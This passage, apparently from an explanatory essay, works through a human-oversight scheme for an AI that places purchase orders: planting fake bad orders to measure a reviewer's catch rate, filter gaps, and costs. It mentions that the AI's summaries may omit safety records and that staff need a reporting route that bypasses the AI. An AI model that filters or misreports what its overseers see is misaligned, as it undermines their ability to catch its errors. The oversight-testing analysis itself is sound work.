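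Mitchell and colleagues give no measured effect for this proposal either. The airport tests offer some indirect support, because the screeners' scores fell when outsiders replaced local testers, but those outsiders were testing the screeners, not doing the screening themselves. Separation also means that a reviewer in an office sees only the order and can't smell the heater burning, as the employee in the shop can. The employee therefore needs a way to report problems to the reviewer without going through the AI.

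Suppose the owner makes this change and pays an outsider to plant 20 bad orders a month among all 16,000 the AI places. The filter passes 16 of them to the new reviewer, and she rejects 12. Without her, those 12 would have gone through, so her oversight is real for the kinds of mistake in the test. The overall catch rate is 60%, with a range of 36% to 81%. The owner also learns that four of the remaining eight never reached her, so the filter needs work, and that she approved the other four, perhaps because the summary left out a safety record.

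Her 12 minutes on each of the 16 orders cost about $96 a month. If the outsider spends an hour on each fake at $30, the total is about $700. About 26 real harmful orders reach her each month. If the fakes raised her catch rate by 5.7 points, as in the letter experiment, she would stop about 1.5 more. The test would pay for itself if each of those would have done more than about $480 of damage, before counting the value of knowing whether she catches 12 bad orders in 20 or only three.
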